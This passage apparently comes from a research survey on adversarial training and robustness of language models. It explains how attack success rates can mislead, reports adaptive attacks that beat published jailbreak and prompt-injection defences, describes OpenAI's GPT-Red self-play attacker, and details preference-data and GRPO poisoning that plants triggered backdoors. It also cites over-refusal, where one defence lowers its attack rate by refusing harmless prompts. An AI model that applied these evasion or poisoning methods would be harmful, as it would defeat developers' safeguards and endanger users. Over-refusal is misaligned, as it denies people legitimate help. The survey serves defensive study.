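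Song and colleagues' results suggest why this could work. Fictional settings succeeded most often against GPT-5-mini, while requests for step-by-step instructions succeeded most often against Claude Opus 4.6, so no one approach was best against both. But the OpenAI evidence is weaker than CoFiBreak's, because Wallace and colleagues give no score for variety and the nine-defender experiment has no single-defender run for comparison. Attacks can also differ from one defender to the next but be repetitive against each of them, so a developer would need to pool the attacks on all nine to give any one defender the benefit of the variety.

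The DPO half of Tava's loop allows an easier way to vary the defender's training data, which Tava did not try. One set of 1,536 attacks contained as many as 889 successes, but the defender trains on at most 64 per round, so the trainer could choose the 64 that are least alike. DPO also accepts pairs from any source, including attacks from earlier rounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose adding outside jailbreaks in varied styles to the defender's training. This could help even if the attacker's own attacks stay narrow, though the added jailbreaks would again be a fixed set.

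## How robustness is measured and how far it carries over to new attacks

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the test attacks, the number of tries and the judge as well as on the defender, so a defender with a low ASR can still be easy to attack. A defender can also have a low ASR only because it refuses almost everything.

### What a low attack success rate can hide

A defence can achieve a low attack success rate (ASR) by refusing many prompts, including harmless ones, as LifelongSA, an earlier defence for Llama 3 8B, shows. Paulus and colleagues compared it with the Llama version of AdvGame. WildJailbreak's harmful prompts succeeded 0.1% of the time against LifelongSA and 6.4% against AdvGame, while DAN prompts succeeded 0.7% of the time against LifelongSA and 42.0% against AdvGame. But LifelongSA answered only 11.2% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, compared with 69.9%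 for AdvGame, and scored 4.4 on Arena-Hard, compared with AdvGame's 41.0.

A lenient judge is harder to notice. Let p be the true share of harmful replies, t the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{measured}}=tp+f(1-p).$$

If t and f were the same for every defender, the judge's mistakes would distort the figures but usually not the defenders' ranking. But training can change t, because a defender may learn to write the kinds of harmful reply that its judge misses. Suppose f is zero, and training lowers p from 40% to 30% and t from 90% to 30%. The measured ASR then falls from 36% to 9%, a drop of three quarters, although p fell by only a quarter. Something similar may have happened with MAGIC's defender, which had an ASR of 1.9% under the judge used in its training and 13.4%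 under GPT-4o.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adversarial text can fool automated judges, which are themselves models. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Small tests also give imprecise estimates of robustness. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 3% at the 95% confidence level.

### How a small success rate adds up

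Real attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q = 4% and k = 50,

$$1-0.96^{50}\approx 0.87.$$

An attacker who fails 96% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and about a 50% chance in 17.

Attempts are rarely independent, though. Some goals are harder than others, and an average of 4% can hide very different situations:

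- If every goal has a success rate of 4%, the attacker reaches 87% of goals in 50 attempts.
- If half the goals have a rate of 8% and the rest are impossible, it reaches 49%.
- If 4% of goals always succeed and the rest never do, it still reaches only 4%.

Differences between goals can only lower the total, because 1 − (1 − q)^k is a concave function of q. Repetitive attacks have a similar effect. If a defender has learned to recognise attacks written as thriller plots, a fiftieth thriller is unlikely to work after 49 have failed.

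An attacker that learns from its failures can do better than the formula predicts. Wallace and colleagues gave a model a fixed number of queries to a defender. In one condition it made separate attempts, and in the other it saw each result before writing the next attack. It had more successes when it saw the results, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. But a company can suspend an account after repeated attacks, which benchmarks usually leave out. The most useful result is therefore a curve of success against number of attempts, reported with what the attacker could see between them.

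### Testing against attackers that adapt

Computer security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a defence works. Nasr and colleagues argue that language model researchers have dropped this assumption. Developers usually test a defence on old attacks, or run a general attack program with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates (ASR) near zero, using whichever attack seemed most likely to beat each one. The options were a gradient method, an attacker model trained with GRPO, a search in which a language model keeps modifying the most promising attacks, and a public competition with more than 500 participants. The ASR exceeded 90% for most of the defences.

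Defences of different designs failed in much the same way. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded more than 95%. The search also raised the ASR against Meta-SecAlign, the DPO-trained defence against prompt injection, from 2% to 96%. Attackers trained with GRPO, by Yin and colleagues and by Shilov and colleagues, had done nearly as well against Meta-SecAlign, so its weakness doesn't depend on one attack method.

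On HarmBench, Nasr and colleagues' GRPO attacker succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks. Four separate filters did little better against the search attack, which beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

MELON is a defence that runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. Their search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about this check, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked.

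These figures do not show how much harder each defence made the attack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no limit on computing power, and they argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of GPUs can beat it in a day. That is a sensible standard for a system that determined attackers will target. A developer choosing between imperfect defences also needs to know what resources an attack requires, which Shilov and colleagues measured for their own defence. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, and that the 12 defences cannot be ranked from their figures because the tests differed.

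A defence can fail even after its designers have tried to test it adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 such defences, which were meant to protect classifiers from inputs altered to fool them. A designer who believes in a defence may stop attacking it too early. Even a careful attack that fails is limited evidence of robustness, because someone else may find a better one.

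By this standard, the evidence for most co-trained defenders is still weak. Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP and GCG against AdvGame with default settings and did not adapt the attacks to it, so the resulting attack success rates of 7% to 25% for Qwen are best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve.

Nasr and colleagues offer some support for co-training. They point out that in image classification, adversarial training produced meaningful robustness only when it optimised attacks during training, and then only against the types of attack it used. None of the 12 defences they tested trained an attacker model alongside a general-purpose defender. The closest was Data Sentinel, a detector trained to withstand optimised attacks, and the GRPO attacker got past it in every case.

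### One untrained model, two sets of scores

Comparisons between co-trained defenders mostly rely on fixed benchmarks, but even these scores are less comparable than they look. AdvGame and AdvGRPO start from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so its scores before training should match, but they differ. The table also shows how far each method reduced the ASR from its own starting point. For AdvGRPO, it uses the defender trained against the 14-billion-parameter attacker.

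| Test | Untrained, AdvGame's tests | Untrained, AdvGRPO's tests | ASR cut by AdvGame | ASR cut by AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, ASR | 31.6% | 18.8% | 85% | 75% |
| WildJailbreak, ASR | 69.6% | 85.9% | 88% | 75% |
| DAN, ASR | 36.3% | 39.3% | 72% | 39% |
| WildGuardTest, ASR | 38.6% | 23.7% | 97% | 93% |
| XSTest, safe questions answered | 82.4% | 95.6% | – | – |

One cause is that the two groups used different judges. Both used a test suite from Ai2, a research institute, but Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the classifier recommended for each benchmark. Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o instead and asked it whether a reply was harmful rather than whether it was a refusal.

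The choice of prompts also affects the measured ASR. For HarmBench and WildGuardTest, AdvGame's main results cover only requests with a ready-made jailbreak. On plain requests, Paulus and colleagues measured much lower ASRs for the untrained model, 11.9% on HarmBench and 3.9% on WildGuardTest. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not specify which HarmBench prompts they gave their defenders. Their ASR of 18.8% lies between AdvGame's figures for plain requests and jailbreaks. This would fit a mixture of the two, but a different judge could also explain it.

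On WildJailbreak, both groups used harmful prompts in jailbreak style, so the gap more likely comes from the judge. A judge that looks for refusals counts a harmless reply as a successful attack if it doesn't refuse. This would raise the ASR, and AdvGRPO's figure is higher. The choice of judge matters even more after training, because AdvGame trains its defender to deflect harmful requests without flatly refusing them. A judge that looked only for refusals would count many of the defender's best replies as failures.

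Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their own measurements with AdvGame's published scores, but the two sets of tests score the same untrained model differently. On XSTest, that model answers 13.2 percentage points more of the safe questions in their tests than in AdvGame's. This difference is larger than the 12.4-point gap between the trained defenders, which answer 93.6% for AdvGRPO and 81.2% for AdvGame. Training lowered the score by 2.0 points for AdvGRPO and 1.2 points for AdvGame, so AdvGRPO's apparent advantage on over-refusal comes from the difference between the tests.

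The tie on HarmBench, where both defenders have an ASR of 4.7%, is equally doubtful. AdvGame cut ASR by a larger proportion on all four attack benchmarks, which is some evidence that it is more robust, but comparing proportions does not fully correct for differences between judges. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies, even a perfect defender will have an ASR of 10%, and dividing by the starting score does not remove that error.

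A fair comparison of defenders would use the same tests for all of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this for attackers by running SEMA's published models on the same goals with the same judge. They could probably have done the same for at least one rival defender, since the Self-RedTeam researchers had provided the Qwen model that Paulus and colleagues tested.

The problem extends beyond these two papers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons or low-validity measurements".

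### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is the largest published case of adversarial self-play. Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker and a varied group of defenders at the same time. Each round goes as follows:

1. The trainer chooses a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as one search result.
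2. GPT-Red drafts attacks and tries them on the defender. It can see how the defender acted, and sometimes also the probabilities of the defender's tokens and comments from judges.
3. GPT-Red submits one final attack. It gets no reward if automatic checks find that the attack breaks the rules.
4. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns reward for resisting and for finishing the original task.
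6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Wallace and colleagues name neither GRPO nor DPO, so their results are evidence about adversarial self-play in general and don't favour either method.

Unlike most of the attackers described so far, GPT-Red can practise in step 2. It can write a program that tests many variants, compare the results and submit the best one. This lets it adapt to a new defender within a single attempt, without changing its weights.

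In the smaller experiments described earlier, where co-training produced the most robust defenders, the attacker's success rate repeatedly dropped as the defender learned to handle one strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker also did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, which is good evidence that the attacker was improving in general and not just adapting to the current defender.

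Wallace and colleagues report in their announcement that they finished training GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5, then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's results therefore show how much a production model can learn from a strong attacker, but they do not directly test co-training.

### How GPT-5.6 handled new attacks

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6. Direct injections come from the user, and indirect ones from material the model reads.

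| Test | Type of injection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's attacks in new settings | Direct | 0.05% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Direct | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red attacking in scenarios from a 2025 competition | Indirect | Under 4% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a task domain kept out of training | Indirect | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the same competition | Indirect | 0% |

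The rates of 0.05% and just under 4% come from different kinds of attack and should not be combined. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, a news report, gives the higher rate as about 3.8% and notes that many attacks would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 would have a 2.5% chance of at least one success at the lower rate and an 86% chance at 3.8%.

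Those 50 attempts would take more work than sending 50 messages, because GPT-Red can practise on the defender before each submission. Wallace and colleagues also ran the indirect test without the additional safeguards of a released product, so they expect real attackers to succeed less often.

The 0.05% failure rate does not apply to all direct injections. Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning succeeded 4.1% of the time, about 80 times as often, though this is still far below GPT-5.1's failure rate of 94.8% against the same kind of attack. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

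Material kept out of training is the best test of how far robustness carries over. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the entire coding-agent domain. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. Some of the failures may be labelling errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can prevent any model from getting a perfect score. Robustness clearly carried over to unfamiliar settings, though it was incomplete.

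The perfect score against human attacks is limited evidence of robustness. (The automatic scoring recorded one successful attack, but inspection showed that this was a mistake.) The test used a fixed set of attacks that people had written for other models, and Nasr and colleagues consider such evidence weak. A new competition in which people write attacks for GPT-5.6 would be more informative.

Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Some of this lead came from testing attacks on the defender first. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single untested attack, and much better when it could try attacks beforehand.

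Nasr and colleagues found the opposite in a similar comparison in 2025, where people succeeded in every scenario and the automated search succeeded in 69%. But they counted a scenario as broken if any one of their several hundred participants broke it, which gave people an advantage. GPT-Red is also a far more capable attacker than the search they used. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

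A larger gap is that Wallace and colleagues do not report a test with an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself. GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so it was unusually well prepared for that attacker. Training an attacker against Meta-SecAlign raised the attack success rate from 4% to 82%. The increase would probably be smaller for GPT-5.6, because GPT-Red had already tested attacks on it during each attempt, but measuring how much smaller would require an experiment.

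Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and did not become robust by refusing legitimate requests, but their announcement gives no scores for either claim. The published robustness results cover only prompt injection. GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and attacks hidden in images, and OpenAI plans to extend its training on all three.

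## Attacks on the training data and rewards

The attacks described so far act through a model's inputs, but an adversary can also tamper with its training data or rewards. DPO treats a wrong preference label the same way as a correct one, and GRPO reinforces high-scoring responses regardless of why they scored well.

Developers who produce their own training data give attackers little to tamper with. SecAlign, for instance, builds its preference pairs by a fixed rule, so there are no human preference labels to corrupt. The risk is greater when preferences come from crowdworkers or a public dataset, or when several organisations share the training.

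Data poisoning means altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Many poisoning attacks are meant to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

### What one flipped label does to DPO

Write s_w and s_l for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the better and worse outputs in a pair, and m for the margin between them. With the correct label, DPO pushes the weights along s_w − s_l with strength βΛ(−m). If someone swaps the labels, DPO pushes the opposite way with strength βΛ(m). The total change in the step is

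$$\beta\,[\Lambda(-m)+\Lambda(m)]\,(s_w-s_l)=\beta\,(s_w-s_l),$$

because the two weights always add up to 1.

At the start of training, correct and flipped labels both have a weight of 0.5, so one flipped label cancels one correct label on an identical pair. Once the margin reaches 2.2, the correct label has a weight of 0.10 and the flipped one 0.90, so one flipped label offsets nine correct ones. The same weighting limits the harm from scattered mistakes. If 10% of the labels on the same comparison are wrong, the updates cancel at a margin of 2.2, where the policy still favours the better output.

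A backdoor avoids that limit because the attacker adds a trigger to the prompts of the poisoned pairs, and almost no clean pair contains it. Nearly every label on a triggered prompt is then wrong, even if such prompts make up only 1% of the dataset.

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proved the identity for log-linear policies, which score each output by a weighted sum of fixed features. For these policies, s_w − s_l stays constant, so anyone with the data can calculate a flip's effect before training. In a full language model, s_w − s_l changes direction as the weights change.

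They also found that an attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips to reach the target policy exactly, where g is the gradient of the clean loss at that policy. They infer that a smaller β may force the attacker to flip more labels, since each flip has less effect. But a smaller β also weakens the correct labels and lets the policy move further from the reference model. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found that a smaller β made poisoning more effective in experiments on real language models.

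### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Pathmanathan and colleagues trained three models of about 7 billion parameters on 42,537 preference pairs about harmlessness. With a trigger, the attack had to poison 4% to 5% of the pairs when they were chosen at random. Choosing the pairs with the most influence on training cut this to 0.5%, or about 212 pairs. For Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of replies to triggered prompts at 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% chosen pairs and 3.43 with 4% random ones. Without a trigger, the attack had to poison about 25% of the data, even with well-chosen pairs.

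The figure of 0.5% is close to a worst case, because choosing the pairs requires a copy of the model already trained on clean data. An anonymous crowdworker would not have one, and the best pairs for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma.

Random poisoning can still work at low rates. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) flipped 1.5% of the DPO pairs for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and got harmful answers to 92.8% of triggered requests. Flipping 2% of the pairs raised this to 100%.

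*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports much weaker results despite poisoning a much larger share of the data. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the ASR was 30% for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. One explanation it offers is that DPO favours the poisoned response over the rejected one without directly making the poisoned response likely. The same weakness underlies likelihood displacement, but here it hinders the attacker. Training also made only one pass through the data, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning grew stronger with more passes.

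Models also differ widely in how vulnerable they are to poisoning. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) poisoned 3% of a preference dataset to make 22 models mention a chosen brand or political topic in response to a trigger. Averaged over four such targets, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen1.5-14B. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the increase was 8 points with 0.5 billion parameters and 78 points with 14 billion, but the larger of two Yi models was more resistant than the smaller. For one brand on Llama 3 8B, changing only the trigger changed the increase from about 5 points to 97.

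Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly linearly with it. For one brand on Llama 3 8B, their fitted line gives a mention rate of 0.25% with 1% poison, 4.5% with 3% and 79% with 5%. For this attack, the line suggests that small amounts of poison have little effect and that the effect then grows very fast, which is nearly the opposite of their conclusion that even a minimal amount can change a model substantially.

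### Filtering the data or changing the loss

Poisoned pairs are hard to find by looking for outliers. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several filters developed for image classifiers. Neither the models' internal representations nor their gradients separated the poisoned pairs from the clean ones, and removing the pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs chosen for their influence but missed most of those chosen at random.

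Changing the loss reduces the effect of poisoning somewhat. On Llama 2 7B, Fu and colleagues measured how far a trigger lowered a reward model's rating of the replies. The rating fell by 30.0 points with DPO and 22.7 with IPO, whose fixed margin limits how much a poisoned pair can change the policy. But poisoning also changed the IPO model's ordinary replies more. The variant rDPO, which corrects for random labelling errors, did little better than DPO, with a drop of 28.6 points.

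The defence in Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, a paper from October 2026, makes no attempt to identify the poison. Flipping a label reverses the direction of s_w − s_l but leaves its length alone. The developer can therefore calculate how much damage each pair could do without knowing which labels are wrong. If at most K of the N labels are wrong, the method removes the K pairs with the largest potential effect. The flips that survive can then change the average gradient by at most

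$$\frac{K}{N-K}\,e_{K+1},$$

where e_{K+1} is the largest potential effect among the remaining pairs. Removing clean data adds an error of its own.

The main test used 160,000 pairs from Reddit discussions. The policy was a set of 384 adjustable weights on features from a small sentence encoder, not a full language model. The table shows the KL divergence from a policy trained on clean data, measured over 100 candidate replies per prompt. In the three attacks, 30% of the labels were wrong.

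| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips on the highest-impact pairs | Flips aimed at a chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with extra regularisation | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with extra regularisation | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

The fall from 0.155 to 0.018 is the best case for trimming, because the attacker had flipped exactly the pairs that the method removes. The remaining 0.018 comes from discarding 30% of the data, and trimming clean data by the same amount gives the same figure. The zero for trimming with no attack assumes that the developer knew there was no attack. When the flips were aimed at a chosen policy, trimming removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and, on its own, did worse than plain DPO. Combining trimming with a penalty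 for moving away from the reference weights helped, but most of the gain came from the penalty.

How well rDPO works depends heavily on the kind of attack. With an assumed error rate of 30%, its correction makes each label's gradient 2.5 times as large at the start of training. Random errors average out, so rDPO has the lowest divergence when labels are flipped at random, but the correction amplifies flips that all serve one aim, since their effects add up.

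Trimming may also be poorly suited to safety training. The pairs with the largest potential effect are those whose two answers differ most, and a refusal paired with a harmful answer is likely to be one of them. Razin and colleagues' work on likelihood displacement suggests that developers should keep such pairs. Yang, Xu and Lai did not test how trimming affects safety training. Their attacks also flip labels without adding a trigger, so it is unknown whether the defence works against backdoors.

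### Why GRPO reinforces a poisoned output in full

GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. Suppose a group of 12 answers to a mathematics question includes three from an adversary, each with correct working, the right final answer and an irrelevant slogan. If the other nine answers are wrong, every token in the adversary's three answers, including the slogan, has an advantage of +1.73. The advantage falls to +0.58 if six of the other nine are right, and to zero if all nine are right.

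Comparing outputs within the group cannot expose the slogan, because it appears only in rewarded answers. In the biodiversity example, GRPO could learn to drop the planted sentence only because a judge penalised it. A program that checks only the final answer would not penalise such a sentence.

Ordinary GRPO has some protection because the policy trains on its own outputs, which would almost never contain the slogan. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies a decentralised version without this protection. Several participants generate answers and exchange them as text, then each scores all the answers and updates its own model as if that model had written them all.

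The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, and one in four participants was malicious. The table shows how the attacks affected the honest participants' models and how well two defences worked.

| Behaviour the attacker wanted | Effect without a defence | Probability check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a fixed phrase | Almost 100% of outputs, in as few as 40 iterations | Stopped it | Stopped it |
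| Importing a code library the attacker controls | More than 50% of outputs | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Writing that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% | Failed | Failed at first, but the behaviour later faded |
| Writing needlessly long answers | More than doubled the length | Failed | Failed |

The attacker's share of the outputs mattered most when all participants answered the same questions, and the attack failed at very low shares. When each participant chose its own questions, the attacker controlled whole groups, and lowering its share made little difference. A KL penalty gave minimal protection even at a weight of 0.1, and it hindered normal learning.

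The probability check rejects an answer if any of its tokens is not among the 50 to which the receiving model assigns the highest probability. It requires all participants to have the same model. It missed the false arithmetic, probably because "5" is a plausible enough token after "2 + 2 =", and it missed the long answers because the model had written them.

The judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads each answer and cancels the reward if it finds something malicious or irrelevant. In a separate test, it accepted only 1.5% of the answers with false arithmetic and 3.8% of those with the added phrase, but it rejected about a quarter of good honest answers. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 96% of the honest answers but let through 37% of those with the added phrase. When the model in training acted as its own judge, it learned to accept everything because it earned no reward for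 rejecting anything.

In the detailed results of *Hail to the Thief*, the probability check never stopped the false arithmetic, and the judge stopped it only after about 50 iterations. The abstract is more favourable, reporting that the defences prevented every attack except the one that lengthens answers. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers that knew about the defences and tried to evade them.

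Attackers cannot use this route when one developer generates all the outputs. Sanderson and colleagues call centralised GRPO essentially robust to preference poisoning, because a rule computes the reward and there are no preference labels to corrupt. That holds for mathematics with known answers, but in adversarial training the judge is usually a model, and anyone who can poison its training data can influence the reward. Sanderson and colleagues' experiments with PPO suggest how hard this would be. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's preference data achieved almost nothing by itself, but it largely succeeded on the larger models when the policy already contained a backdoor from an earlier training stage.

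### Harmful fine-tuning and attempts to repair it

Further training can undo a model's safeguards, sometimes without the user intending it. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to remove safeguards from models whose weights can be trained.

Preference training on clean data can repair some of this damage. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that included 4,500 examples of refusals. Poisoning 90 of these (2%) produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. DPO or PPO on clean data then reduced its success rate to nearly zero.

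The repair fails if some of the later data is also poisoned. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the DPO pairs gave an ASR of 100%, compared with 92.8% for poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs alone. The combined attack used fewer poisoned examples, about 450 instead of 640, which strengthens the case made by Sanderson and colleagues. They treat the two attacks as equal in size because the percentages add up to 1.5% in each.

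They conclude that preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it. But in one of their experiments, a Llama model went through poisoned fine-tuning and then a clean DPO stage, and a poisoned reward model in a third stage could not reactivate the backdoor. The backdoor may therefore survive in a form that only some later training can reactivate.

This kind of repair also works only if the developer trains the model last. A company that fine-tunes a model on a customer's data can run clean preference training afterwards, before the customer gets access. Once the company has published the weights, it cannot ensure that its training comes last, because anyone who downloads them can train the model again.
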